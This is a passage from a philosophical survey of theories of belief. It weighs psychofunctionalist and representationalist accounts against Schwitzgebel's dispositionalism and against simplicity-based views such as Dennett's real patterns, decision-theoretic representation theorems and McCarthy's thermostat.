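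Block's doubts are mainly about feelings. It is hard to believe that there is anything it is like to be the nation of China with a body attached. His case that the system has no beliefs is weaker. If the body takes an umbrella when clouds gather, cancels the picnic and explains why, it is not absurd to say that the system believes it will rain. So liberalism seems a smaller problem for an analysis of belief than for one of pain.

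Psychofunctionalists can exclude many such systems. The citizens could reproduce everything that ordinary people know about minds without remembering or reasoning by the processes that psychologists find in human beings. Block suspects that we doubt the system has a mind partly because we assume that our mental states depend on having the psychology or the nervous system we have. Psychofunctionalists can't exclude every such system, though, since a larger team could copy the human processes too.

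But a definition that excludes the Chinese system may also exclude Martians. Suppose Martians talk, plan and argue as well as we do, but psychologists discover that they remember and reason by quite different processes. If beliefs are states that play the roles described by human psychology, these Martians have no beliefs. Block calls this failing chauvinism and holds that no version of functionalism can avoid both chauvinism and liberalism.

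### What psychofunctionalists can say about Martians

A definition taken from science need not include everything that scientists know about human beings. Physiologists count a fish's heart as a heart even though it lacks the four chambers of a human one. Similarly, psychofunctionalists can define belief by the more general laws, which Martians might share, and leave out laws that hold only for humans. But it is hard to say how general the laws should be. A definition loose enough to cover every possible Martian may also cover the nation of China.

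Block's later work suggests that this difficulty is less serious than it seems. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* he imagines that Martian and human psychologists compare their findings and discover that the two species differ throughout, as though their designers had made different engineering decisions. He says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. He still maintains that intelligence depends on the processes behind behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. These views are consistent because an account of intelligence can rule out some kinds of internal process without requiring the human kind.

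Another reply is to define belief separately for each species, as Lewis did for pain, so that humans would have human belief and Martians would have Martian belief. But we would still need to explain what makes both of them belief, and the explanation will probably be that they play the role everyday psychology describes.

Finally, a psychofunctionalist could accept that Martians have no beliefs, just as Twin Earth has no water. Martians would have something that does a similar job, and we could still talk with them and would still owe them decent treatment. This is consistent, but it implies that Rudolfo, the tax lawyer from space, would have no beliefs either if he turned out to be different enough inside. Schwitzgebel thinks we would know such visitors had beliefs, whatever was inside them. If representationalists agree, they seem to concede that inner structure isn't needed, and if they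 disagree, they have to doubt something that looks obvious. They can reply that such rich behaviour is strong evidence of the right inner structure, so it is reasonable to call the aliens believers before anyone has examined them. That explains our confidence, but it also means an examination could show we were wrong.

### Beliefs as stored representations

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum have tried to write the scientific definition that earlier psychofunctionalists only promised. They say that the earlier efforts made no progress because the only law anyone offered was that people do what they believe will get them what they want. They think this happened by historical accident, because Fodor and Block worked closely with cognitive psychologists and overlooked social psychologists, who had been studying since the 1950s how people change their minds.

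On their account, a person who believes that it will rain has a certain relation to a mental representation, which is built out of parts much as a sentence is built out of words. Somebody who hopes that it will rain has a different relation to the same representation. What makes the first relation belief is that it obeys certain laws, roughly these:

1. People acquire beliefs automatically.
2. Evidence against something they believe makes them uncomfortable.
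3. They then change their beliefs in ways that relieve the discomfort.
4. Beliefs grow stronger over time if left alone, and more so if people keep returning to them.
5. The more often a belief becomes active, the more easily it comes to mind.

These laws take the place of the platitudes in T. Few ordinary people would list them, and most would probably deny the first.

Fodor supplied one argument for representations with parts. Anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can usually also think that the mouse sees the tiger, which is easy to explain if both thoughts are built from the same pieces. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add experimental evidence. In 1956 Jerome Bruner and colleagues reported that people asked to pick out the spades and clubs from a deck were faster and made fewer errors than people asked to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although these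 are the same cards. People who believe they must avoid two suits seem to use a representation that contains "not", which takes extra work to apply.

Dispositionalists can describe this result by saying that one group is disposed to sort more slowly than the other. They can't explain the difference without mentioning how people represent the instructions, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that mentioning this concedes the argument. The result does support structured representations in this case. But the participants had just read the instructions and were keeping them in mind, so the experiment provides little evidence about the form in which anyone stores the belief that the fridge is in the kitchen.

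Laws 2 and 3 come from the theory of cognitive dissonance. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a very boring task, turning knobs, and then asked them to tell the next student that it was fun. Some received $20 for this lie and others $1. The students who got $1 later said they had liked the task more than the $20 group did. According to dissonance theorists, $20 was reason enough to lie, but students who had lied for $1 needed another way to keep thinking well of themselves, so they came to believe the task had been fun.

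A psychofunctionalist can say that two beliefs conflicted and one gave way. Dispositionalists can say that the students' dispositions changed, and can include the discomfort among them, but they have no account of the mechanism. How much this matters depends on the strength of the evidence for the mechanism, which has become weaker. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication of a related essay-writing experiment in 39 laboratories. Dissonance theorists had predicted a difference in attitude between people who felt free to refuse to write against their own opinion and people who didn't, but they found none. An analysis tied to current psychology has to be revised whenever the psychology changes.

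### Do people believe whatever they read?

According to the first law, people acquire beliefs automatically. The best-known support for this is *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone 1990), which compares two old theories about what happens when somebody takes in a statement. Descartes thought we first understand the statement and then decide whether to accept or reject it. Spinoza thought we accept the statement in the act of understanding it, and that rejecting it takes a further step.

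The difference is like that between two librarians. One puts a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on every work of non-fiction, so an untagged book is one nobody has checked. The other tags only the novels. If someone interrupts her before she tags a new novel, she will later take it for non-fiction. Interrupting people while they think about a statement should therefore show which system the mind uses.

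In the first experiment, 35 women at the University of Texas read 28 statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The words were nonsense, so nobody could have prior knowledge of them. Each statement stayed on the screen for eight seconds. After most statements the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone sounded less than a second later, and the student had to press a button at once. At the end the students said whether each statement had been true or false, or that they had seen it but never learned which it was, or that they hadn't seen it.

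| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True statements they identified correctly | 55% | 58% |
| False statements they identified correctly | 55% | 35% |
| True statements they called false | 22% | 17% |
| False statements they called true | 21% | 33% |

Interruption made students worse at recognising false statements but had little effect on how well they recognised true ones, as Spinoza's theory implies. Gilbert and colleagues also tested the students on statements that they had never seen. When students misjudged one of these, they were more likely to call it false than true, which suggests that they had not simply forgotten the false statements and guessed "true".

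In the second experiment, 20 women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy. Interruption reduced correct answers about the fake smiles from 65% to 35% but had no such effect for genuine ones. The result was the same when the women knew that a smile was fake before they saw it. The experimenters took this as a sign that people can't simply choose to be sceptical in advance. In a third experiment, 30 students learned facts about an invented animal, the glark. They were more likely to judge a false sentence about glarks true if they had already speed-read it.

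The samples are small, and each person in the first two experiments saw only two false items with an interruption. The increase from 21% to 33% also fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993) provided further support. Gilbert and two colleagues gave people false information about a criminal defendant, and it affected the sentences recommended by those who had to do something else at the same time.

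The materials of the first experiment raise another doubt. Someone who learns that "A twyrin is a doctor" is false still knows almost nothing about what a twyrin is, unlike someone who learns that it is true. An interrupted student might therefore remember only that "twyrin" went with "doctor" and answer "true". The check with unseen statements doesn't rule this out, because the students had no pairing to remember for those statements.

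Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with plausible and implausible statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, people mistook false ones for true more often than true ones for false, as in the original experiment. When the statements were implausible, people more often mistook true ones for false. This seems to count against the claim that people initially accept everything. A follower of Spinoza could reply that people accept an implausible statement for a moment and reject it long before the word "true" appears. That may be right, but then the experiment can't distinguish Spinoza's view from Descartes's, because people who assess each statement as they read it would give the same answers.

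Even if the original result is sound, it may not be about belief. Mandelbaum concludes that when you are told that dogs are made of paper, you believe it, and still believe it after rejecting it as absurd. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, cites this as an example of the odd conclusions representationalists can reach. After being told that dogs are made of paper, you still wouldn't keep your dog out of the rain or expect it to tear. A dispositionalist can accept that the brain stores false statements and that these sometimes cause mistakes, but still deny that you believed them. The women who misjudged defendants are a better case for belief, since false information influenced a decision. But a dispositionalist can also treat that influence as relevant to whether the women believed the information.

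### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Defenders of the Spinozan view also point to beliefs that survive the loss of their evidence. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them scores unrelated to their performance. They told some students that they had got 24 out of 25 right, and others only 10. The experimenters then explained that they had made the scores up. When the students estimated how well they had really done, those given high scores still gave higher estimates than those given low ones. The effect largely disappeared if the experimenters also explained that false impressions tend to persist like this.

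A psychofunctionalist can explain this by saying that the belief "I am good at this" has its own representation, which remains in memory after the student learns that the score was false. A dispositionalist can just as easily say that a student believes she is good at the task if she expects to do well next time and feels confident about it, even though she knows the score was false. Both sides can also accept the same explanation of why the belief persists. While the student trusted the score, she probably thought of reasons for it, such as being a good judge of people, and nobody told her that those reasons were false. The experiment is important evidence about how beliefs change, but it doesn't show what a belief is.

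### Beliefs in separate stores

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the mind keeps beliefs in many separate stores, or fragments, which can contradict one another. David Lewis, for example, reported that he had believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that the railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. Presumably he used different beliefs on different occasions and never put them together.

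They apply the idea to a mother who insists that her son doesn't smoke marijuana but feels dread when he comes home late with red eyes. On their account, she believes both that he smokes it and that he doesn't. The two beliefs are in different stores, and what she says and does depends on which store she is using. They give the same explanation for a person who sincerely argues for racial equality but crosses the street to avoid black people.

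Schwitzgebel says that nobody can have contradictory beliefs, because nobody can have both sets of dispositions at once, just as nobody can be both an extravert and an introvert. He thinks the mother is in between. He allows that she might have contradictory representations, but he thinks it doesn't help to say that she believes both things, because to make sense of that claim we would have to explain when she acts one way and when she acts the other, and that explanation would already give us the dispositional description.

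This evidence supports the view that beliefs are fragmented better than it supports representationalism. Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who didn't think of beliefs as sentences in the head, also held that our beliefs are fragmented. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that without separate stores, calling beliefs "fragmented" only redescribes the inconsistent behaviour. Mandelbaum and Ballarini, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, add that one person may have several copies of the same belief in different stores. If so, somebody who corrects a mistake in one setting may go on making it in another, and researchers could test when this happens. A successful theory of this kind would explain much more than a list of the mother's dispositions does. But so far the argument for separate stores rests largely on cases like hers, and a dispositionalist can describe all of these cases.

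### Schwitzgebel's three problems

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, objects that representationalists commit themselves to too much about how the mind works. He raises three problems.

The Problem of Causal Specification is about which representation causes an action. Cynthia gets up from the couch because she believes that there is beer in the fridge. She also believes that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door, that there are at least three cheap bottled beers in the usual place, and so on. If the description can vary in nine ways, with ten options for each, there are a billion such beliefs. Schwitzgebel thinks it absurd to suppose that exactly one of these representations, or exactly 37 of them, caused Cynthia to get up.

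A representationalist might suggest that Cynthia has a single detailed representation, perhaps like a map, from which all these beliefs follow. Schwitzgebel answers that too much follows from such a map. If it contains a triangle, it follows that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but Cynthia may know no geometry. She also could not attend to the whole map at once, so the representationalist would again have to say which part moved her.

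The card-sorting experiment offers a partial answer, because it suggests that we can sometimes tell which of two equivalent representations a person is using. But nobody has shown anything like this for the beer example, and there is no reason to expect one correct answer for every action. A modest representationalist could accept that it is often indeterminate which representation caused an action, but this would bring her view closer to Schwitzgebel's.

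The Problem of Tacit Belief concerns which beliefs a person has stored. Someone who believes that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and fewer than 127. It seems unlikely that each of these is stored separately. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that scientists can use response times to find out which beliefs are stored, because people take longer to work something out than to retrieve it. People should therefore be slower to agree that there are fewer than 127 planets than that there are eight. As Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit, response times are only a rough guide, because you might take longer to recall an old password than to work out that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents called Bush.

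This is a good answer to the question of what is stored. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count only stored representations as beliefs in the literal sense. On their view, if you have never considered whether there are fewer than 127 planets, you don't literally believe that there are, though you would agree at once if asked. Other representationalists count whatever a person can easily infer as a tacit belief. That fits ordinary usage better, but it means a person can have a belief without having a representation with that content.

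The Problem of Indiscrete Belief is about beliefs that come and go gradually. At college Schwitzgebel knew the surname of his roommate's best friend. Over the years he lost the ability to recall it, though he would still have recognised it on a list. Later he would have recognised it only sometimes, and eventually he forgot it completely. There was no moment when he stopped believing that this was the man's name. A stored representation, however, seems to be either there or not.

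Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the representation may be there all along while access to it declines. Access comes in degrees, since a memory may be available to more or fewer mental processes, in more or fewer circumstances, and with more or less effort. Psychologists can test this by varying the conditions under which people try to remember. The reply seems right about memory, but it implies that Schwitzgebel may have fully believed something for years even though almost nothing could bring it to mind. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept such results. They expect everyday judgements about who believes what to fail in many cases, and take this as a reason to consult scientists instead.

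Schwitzgebel also argues that dispositionalism serves some scientists better. Developmental psychologists disagree about the age at which children understand that a hidden object still exists or that other people can have false beliefs. Schwitzgebel observes that those who favour an early age reject the harder tests, while those who favour a late age reject the easier ones. If children acquire such a belief gradually, good tests should give different ages, and no single age is right. The argument isn't decisive, because a representationalist could say that access to a representation develops gradually, but it does answer the complaint that dispositionalists have nothing to offer science.

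Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object mainly that dispositionalism is shallow. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and a disposition to fetch beer likewise needs some mental event to set it off. They think that this event is the activation of a representation, and that we should accept the existence of whatever our best explanations mention. Schwitzgebel agrees that something inside Cynthia explains what she does. But he compares the representationalist to someone who insists that extraverts must have an internal switch set to "E", because otherwise nothing would explain their behaviour. He welcomes deep explanations when we have them, but he thinks nobody has shown that believing something usually involves a stored representation with that same content.

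The dispute on this point is about evidence, and both sides could accept the authority of scientific psychology. Schwitzgebel has said that he would give up dispositionalism if scientists could point to the structure a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school. Elsewhere he is less willing to defer to scientists, and says that dispositionalists could accept such a discovery without defining belief by it. A psychofunctionalist would compare this to accepting that all water is H2O but refusing to say that this is what water is. Schwitzgebel's reason concerns the purpose of the concept of belief. He argues that what we care about when we ascribe beliefs is how people act, think and feel.

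## The view that simplicity decides

A complete list of Lewis's platitudes would fill many pages, and the finished theory that psychofunctionalists hope for would fill many more. Some philosophers suspect that belief and desire can't be that complicated. Ordinary people predict one another from a few guesses about what each thinks and wants, and perhaps a good analysis could be just as simple. But "simple" can describe an analysis, an interpretation of one person's behaviour, or a theory of what goes on inside her.

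### Three things called simplicity

An analysis is simple if it has few clauses. Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) gives one of the shortest. On his account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. The woman with the umbrella wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain, and carrying an umbrella would keep her dry if it rained. The analysis covers her case without separate platitudes about clouds or good suits.

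Her behaviour also fits a desire to get wet combined with a belief that umbrellas pour water on their owners. Stalnaker saw this problem and added the causal condition that beliefs carry information about a person's surroundings when all goes well. Nothing in the woman's surroundings would give her that belief about umbrellas. The condition improves the analysis but makes it longer.

Stalnaker also simplified his analysis by treating the content of a belief as the set of possible situations in which the belief is true, which let him do without inner sentences. But a truth of mathematics holds in every possible situation, so on this account anyone who believes that two and two make four believes every theorem. Stalnaker tried to explain this away by suggesting that mathematics students learn which sentences express the single truth that all theorems share. Few people would have accepted this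 result if the analysis had been less simple.

Decision theorists can offer an analysis that is just as short. They assign numbers to how strongly a person believes things and how much she wants things, and say that the right numbers are the ones that give her choices the highest expected value.

Dennett cares more about how much an interpreter can predict from a few beliefs and desires than about the number of clauses in an analysis. Three or four ascriptions may be enough to predict what a commuter will do all week. Such an interpretation is simple even if the commuter's brain is complex, and even if a philosopher's explanation of interpretation is long.

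Many comparative psychologists want to posit as few kinds of inner state as possible. They often cite Morgan's canon, C. Lloyd Morgan's 1894 rule that an animal's action should not be explained by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn this. Tony used to push his head between the railings to look at the road, and one day he happened to lift the latch. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches. But psychologists already need habits and associations to explain other things that dogs do, so they can use them to explain this too, without adding beliefs about latches.

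The canon can favour a longer description over a shorter one. Saying that Tony wants to go out and believes that lifting the latch will open the gate takes one sentence, whereas a full account of his habits could take pages. Morgan granted that reasoning often seems the simpler explanation of what an animal does, but denied that this was any guide to whether the explanation was true. The primatologist Frans de Waal has also argued that, for apes, it takes fewer assumptions to suppose that closely related species that act alike do so for the same reasons. So a psychologist who appeals to simplicity has to specify what should be kept to a minimum.

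### Real patterns

In "True Believers", Dennett used a story about Martians to explain why the success of a compact interpretation tells us something about the person. The Martians are such good physicists that they can predict human movements particle by particle. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But Dennett thinks they miss something real, because they don't notice that the stockbroker could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market.

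He then imagines a contest between a Martian and a human, who both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction only after calculating the whole journey, including the moment when the driver brakes and avoids a collision, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

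*Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) makes the idea more exact. Dennett had a computer print six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so each frame had five black bars. The computer also changed some dots at random, a few in the cleanest frame and so many in the worst that nobody can see any bars.

Suppose you want to send one of these frames to a friend. You could list all 900 dots, using one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) for each. Describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits for the cleanest frame, but saves nothing for the worst, which has too many exceptions. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett borrows this definition and proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data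 is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell will be on at the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are on now, will stay as it is if exactly two are, and will otherwise be off. Some groups of cells travel across the grid, and enough of them could in principle be used to build a computer that plays chess. A chess-playing machine that could also copy itself would take about ten trillion cells. An observer could predict its future by applying the rule to every cell at every step. But an observer who realises that it is playing chess can just ask what White's best move is. She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may damage the machine, but she saves an enormous amount of work.

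An interpreter can find almost any pattern in almost anything, though, by making the interpretation complex enough. For example, someone could assign chess moves to the ripples on a pond, one at a time, so that the ripples represent a brilliant game. Millhouse, in *Really Real Patterns*, therefore asks how hard it is to interpret a system faithfully as having a given pattern. A short computer program can do the interpreting if the pattern is really there, but a program for the pond would need a separate entry for every ripple.

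McAllister identifies two tests for a pattern in Dennett's work. The pattern must allow an economical description, and it must be projectable, which means that it extends to new cases. A summary of last year's lottery numbers may be slightly shorter than the full list, but it won't help anyone predict future draws.

### The price of a description

We can compare rival descriptions of a person by measuring their length in bits. Suppose a commuter takes her umbrella on some mornings but not others, and we want to send a friend an exact record of 1,000 mornings. The friend already has the weather forecasts and barometer readings. A plain list takes 1,000 bits.

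Alternatively, we can tell our friend that the commuter wants to stay dry, believes the forecast and dislikes carrying things. Suppose this takes 60 bits in a code we have agreed on, and gives the wrong answer on 5% of the mornings. We then have to send corrections. If a description is wrong on a fraction e of the mornings, an efficient code for the corrections costs about this much per morning:

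H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Corrections take few bits when errors are rare, but as many bits as the plain list when the error rate is 50%. At an error rate of 5%, H(e) is about 0.286, so the corrections take 286 bits and the whole message takes 346.

A rival description leaves out beliefs and desires. It says only that she takes the umbrella when the needle of the barometer in her hall is below a certain mark. This mechanical rule is shorter, at 40 bits, and how well it does depends on how often it is wrong:

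| Description | Length in bits | Mornings it gets wrong | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 1,000 | none | 0 | 1,000 |
| Beliefs and desires | 60 | 5% | 286 | 346 |
| Mechanical rule, if inaccurate | 40 | 20% | 722 | 762 |
| Mechanical rule, if accurate | 40 | 4% | 242 | 282 |

The description in terms of beliefs and desires is clearly better if the rule is wrong on 20% of the mornings, but the rule is better if it is wrong on only 4%. Because the rule itself is 20 bits shorter, the two are still about equal when it is wrong on 5.5%. Researchers who test machines for goals make similar statistical comparisons.

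By Dennett's criterion, the commuter's beliefs are real even if the rule gives a shorter description, because the description that mentions them takes 346 bits, far fewer than the list. Even the inaccurate rule, at 762 bits, describes a real pattern. A philosopher who wants simplicity to decide whether the commuter has beliefs needs a stricter standard, on which only the shortest description counts. But on that standard, discovering an accurate rule about barometers would show that the commuter never believed the forecast, even though predictions from her beliefs would be as accurate as before.

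The comparison is also unfair to beliefs if it covers only umbrellas. A woman who believes that it will rain may also cancel a picnic, bring in the washing and tell her sister to drive carefully. The barometer rule doesn't cover any of these actions, so we would need a separate rule for each. If we count all these rules, the description in terms of beliefs may well be the simpler one again.

The amount of evidence matters too. At these error rates, the 60-bit description saves space over a plain list only once there are about 85 mornings to describe. This seems reasonable for an observer, who needs some evidence before ascribing beliefs to a stranger, but it would be odd to conclude that the stranger herself had no beliefs until she had made 85 choices. So we have to count the choices she would make as well as those somebody recorded.

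A harder problem is that the 60-bit figure depends on using a code in which "wants" and "believes" are short words. In a code built for barometers, the same description might take 600 bits. Mathematicians have proved that, for any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the data. This difference is negligible for enormous amounts of data, but it can easily exceed the 64 bits that separate the two best descriptions of the commuter.

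We often don't need an exact copy. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works much harder. Brown may say that his pattern is more real. Jones can answer that he is getting just as rich, perhaps richer, because he has time to place more bets. Dennett thinks both patterns are real and the choice between them depends on how much errors and effort matter.

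### When two interpretations fit equally well

Jones and Brown could disagree about a person in the same way. In Dennett's example, they interpret a woman called Ella and agree about most, but not all, of what she believes and wants. Each sometimes predicts her behaviour correctly when the other doesn't, and neither can find a pattern in his errors that would help him improve. Brown might even predict that she will kill herself when Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett says that if both interpretations are equally compact and reliable over the long run, no deeper fact has to settle which describes her real beliefs.

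Dennett doubts that this matters much in practice. In a note to "True Believers", he borrows a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy. A codebreaker with one short message may find two unrelated ways to read it, but with a thousand pages there is almost certainly only one. Similarly, many combinations of belief and desire fit a woman's single walk with an umbrella, but few would still fit after a year of her life.

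Lewis had hoped for something similar. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974) he imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis gives several principles for doing this, including that we should suppose Karl believes and wants roughly what a person with his history ought to, and that his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Simplicity matters when we interpret his language, because the rules that assign meanings to his sentences should be reasonably simple and uniform. Lewis said that if anyone proved that two very different interpretations could satisfy all these principles perfectly, this would only show that some principles were missing.

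By 1983, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals", Lewis had found one that he thought was missing. Suppose Karl eats well and looks both ways before he crosses the road. We would say that he wants a long life. But perhaps he wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants one that lasts an even number of weeks. If he knows he was born on a Tuesday, either desire would lead him to do the same things. Lewis rules out the strange desire because its content is less natural. In his sense, the more natural properties are those that mark real similarities between things, and he held that we should interpret people as having beliefs and desires about these properties where we can.

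This also seems to solve the problem about codes. Someone could invent a language in which a single short word stands for the Monday desire and "long life" takes a paragraph to define. Lewis can say that this makes no difference, because naturalness doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary. But this answer requires us to accept an objective ranking of properties. Lewis thought that the most natural properties were those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that the longer a property's definition in those terms, the less natural it is. By this measure umbrellas and birthdays rank very low, though people have plenty of beliefs about them. Lewis only needs to compare rivals, and "umbrella" may still rank above "umbrella unless it is Monday", but nobody has worked out the definitions that would show this.

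### Zynda's example

Some rivals differ in how strongly a person believes things, and agree on what she believes. Naturalness can't choose between these. Decision theorists use the word "credence" for a degree of belief, usually measured from 0 to 1, and "utility" for how much a person values an outcome. Suppose that the commuter's credence in rain is 0.3. If she takes her umbrella, the outcome has a utility of 8 for her whatever the weather. If she leaves it, the utility is 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry. We get the expected utility of each option by multiplying each utility by the matching credence and adding up the results:

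- taking it: 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 8 = 8
- leaving it: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7

Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage proved what are now called representation theorems. These say, roughly, that if a person's preferences are orderly enough, there is exactly one set of credences obeying the laws of probability, and one set of utilities (apart from the choice of scale), on which she maximises expected utility. Cozic and Hill (2015) point out in *Representation theorems and the semantics of decision-theoretic concepts* that one claim made for these theorems is that they define the concepts of decision theory. If that is right, a person's choices determine her beliefs and desires, and there are no rival interpretations to choose between on grounds of simplicity.

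In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda (2000) showed that this works only if we assume from the start that she maximises expected utility. We can replace each credence p with 9p + 1, which makes her credence in rain 3.7 and her credence in dry weather 7.3. We then change her decision rule so that she multiplies each utility by the new credence, subtracts the utility, and adds up the results.

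- taking it: (3.7 × 8 − 8) + (7.3 × 8 − 8) = 72
- leaving it: (3.7 × 0 − 0) + (7.3 × 10 − 10) = 63

She still takes the umbrella. The new totals are always nine times the old ones, because (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu, so every preference stays the same. But the new credences aren't probabilities. Certainty is now 10, while her credences in rain and in dry weather add up to 11.

More evidence about her choices won't help us decide between Zynda's two readings. McCarthy's codebreaker could use a longer text to rule out an unrelated reading, but Zynda's readings are related by a formula, so both will fit her choices however many we observe.

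The ordinary rule is simpler because it has one step fewer. Zynda himself recognised that someone might appeal to simplicity to single out the probabilities. Whether this is a good reason depends on whether the two descriptions describe the same state of mind. If they do, they are like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the simpler one is only more convenient. If they don't, it is hard to see why the state with the shorter formula should be more likely to exist. Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* presses this question on people who think that credences are real. Until they say which differences are only notational, it isn't clear what they mean by saying that somebody has a credence of 0.3.

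*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains why looking inward and identifying credence with a feeling of conviction is a poor way to break the tie. If credence were such a feeling, the laws of probability would imply that a rational person has the strongest possible feeling of conviction about every truth of logic, and there is no obvious reason why she should. It would also be unclear why the feeling should guide her choices.

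According to Meacham and Weisberg's *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), Zynda himself proposes that only the features shared by all the rival descriptions are real. Meacham and Weisberg give a more extreme replacement than 9p + 1, namely 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns a credence of 0 into −1, a credence of 0.5 into 0, and certainty into infinity. With a suitable decision rule, it fits the same preferences. Only the order of the credences stays the same under such changes, so on this proposal we can say that the commuter thinks dry weather more likely than rain, but not that she thinks it much more likely.

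Meacham and Weisberg think that this loses too much. You would hardly need to deliberate about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The obvious explanation is that your credences are far apart in the first case and close together in the second. If credences were only an order, we would also have to stop saying that one person is more confident of something than another is. These are good reasons to think that credences have more structure than an order, and they rest on how people deliberate and how their confidence compares, not on simplicity.

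### Representing a mind and describing it

Meacham and Weisberg also object more broadly to defining credences and utilities as the numbers that fit a person's choices. A cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes is hit on the head and acquires all of Moriarty's credences and utilities, while his preferences stay the same. He now thinks one plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he values that outcome highly, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old credences and utilities, which no longer describe his mind.

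A defender of the definition could say this case is impossible because a man who reliably protects Adler can't really value her being in danger. But that is the point in dispute, and we do accept that smaller conflicts of this sort occur. Meacham and Weisberg note that many people who know cockroaches are harmless would leave the room rather than brush one off the desk.

Real people also break the rules that the theorems require. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that most people preferred a certain 2,400 Israeli pounds to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people also preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The second problem is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options, so no set of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg add that many of us would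 drive across town to save $10 on groceries that cost $50 nearby, but not on a computer that costs $2,295 nearby.

Decision theorists can reply that the definition is an approximation, like most of science. Engineers use Newton's mechanics every day even though it is false. But psychologists have other theories, including Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, that are just as abstract and fit people's choices better. In the example of the commuter's 1,000 mornings, these theories take a few more bits to state but save many more in corrections. If simplicity means the shortest complete description, it may count against expected utility.

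Finally, Meacham and Weisberg consider whether the definition could be a good explication in Carnap's sense. They agree that it is simple and precise. But Carnap also wanted an explication to be fruitful and to apply to most of the same cases as the original concept, and simplicity can't make up for the definition's failures on these counts. People's preferences break the rules, so a strict definition implies that hardly anyone has credences or utilities. Advising people to maximise expected utility also becomes pointless, because everyone who has credences and utilities in the defined sense already does so.

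### The thermostat

A very short analysis also risks counting too many things as believers. In "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979), McCarthy argued that even a thermostat has beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, but he thought it would be arbitrary to leave out the simplest cases, like leaving zero and one out of the number system because nobody needs arithmetic to count so few things. This is an appeal to the simplicity of the analysis, which would need an extra clause to exclude thermostats.

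Dennett accepts the thermostat as the most limited case of a believer. He thinks it doesn't even have beliefs about heat, because the same device, connected differently, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it eyes that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs it could do without being rebuilt, until the only sensible way to interpret its states is as beliefs about the temperature of one particular room. Dennett says there is no point in this process at which real belief begins.

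This explains well why a thermostat's beliefs, if it has any, have so little content, but it is a less convincing reason for saying that it has any. Dennett excluded the lectern because treating it as a believer didn't help anyone predict it. Treating a thermostat as one doesn't help much either, once you know that it switches the boiler on below 65 degrees. Dennett can't say that it is a believer for householders but not for engineers, because he insists that whether something is a believer doesn't depend on the observer's cleverness. His best option is to say that a system is a believer to the extent that the intentional stance improves on other descriptions of it, and that for a thermostat the improvement is close to zero.

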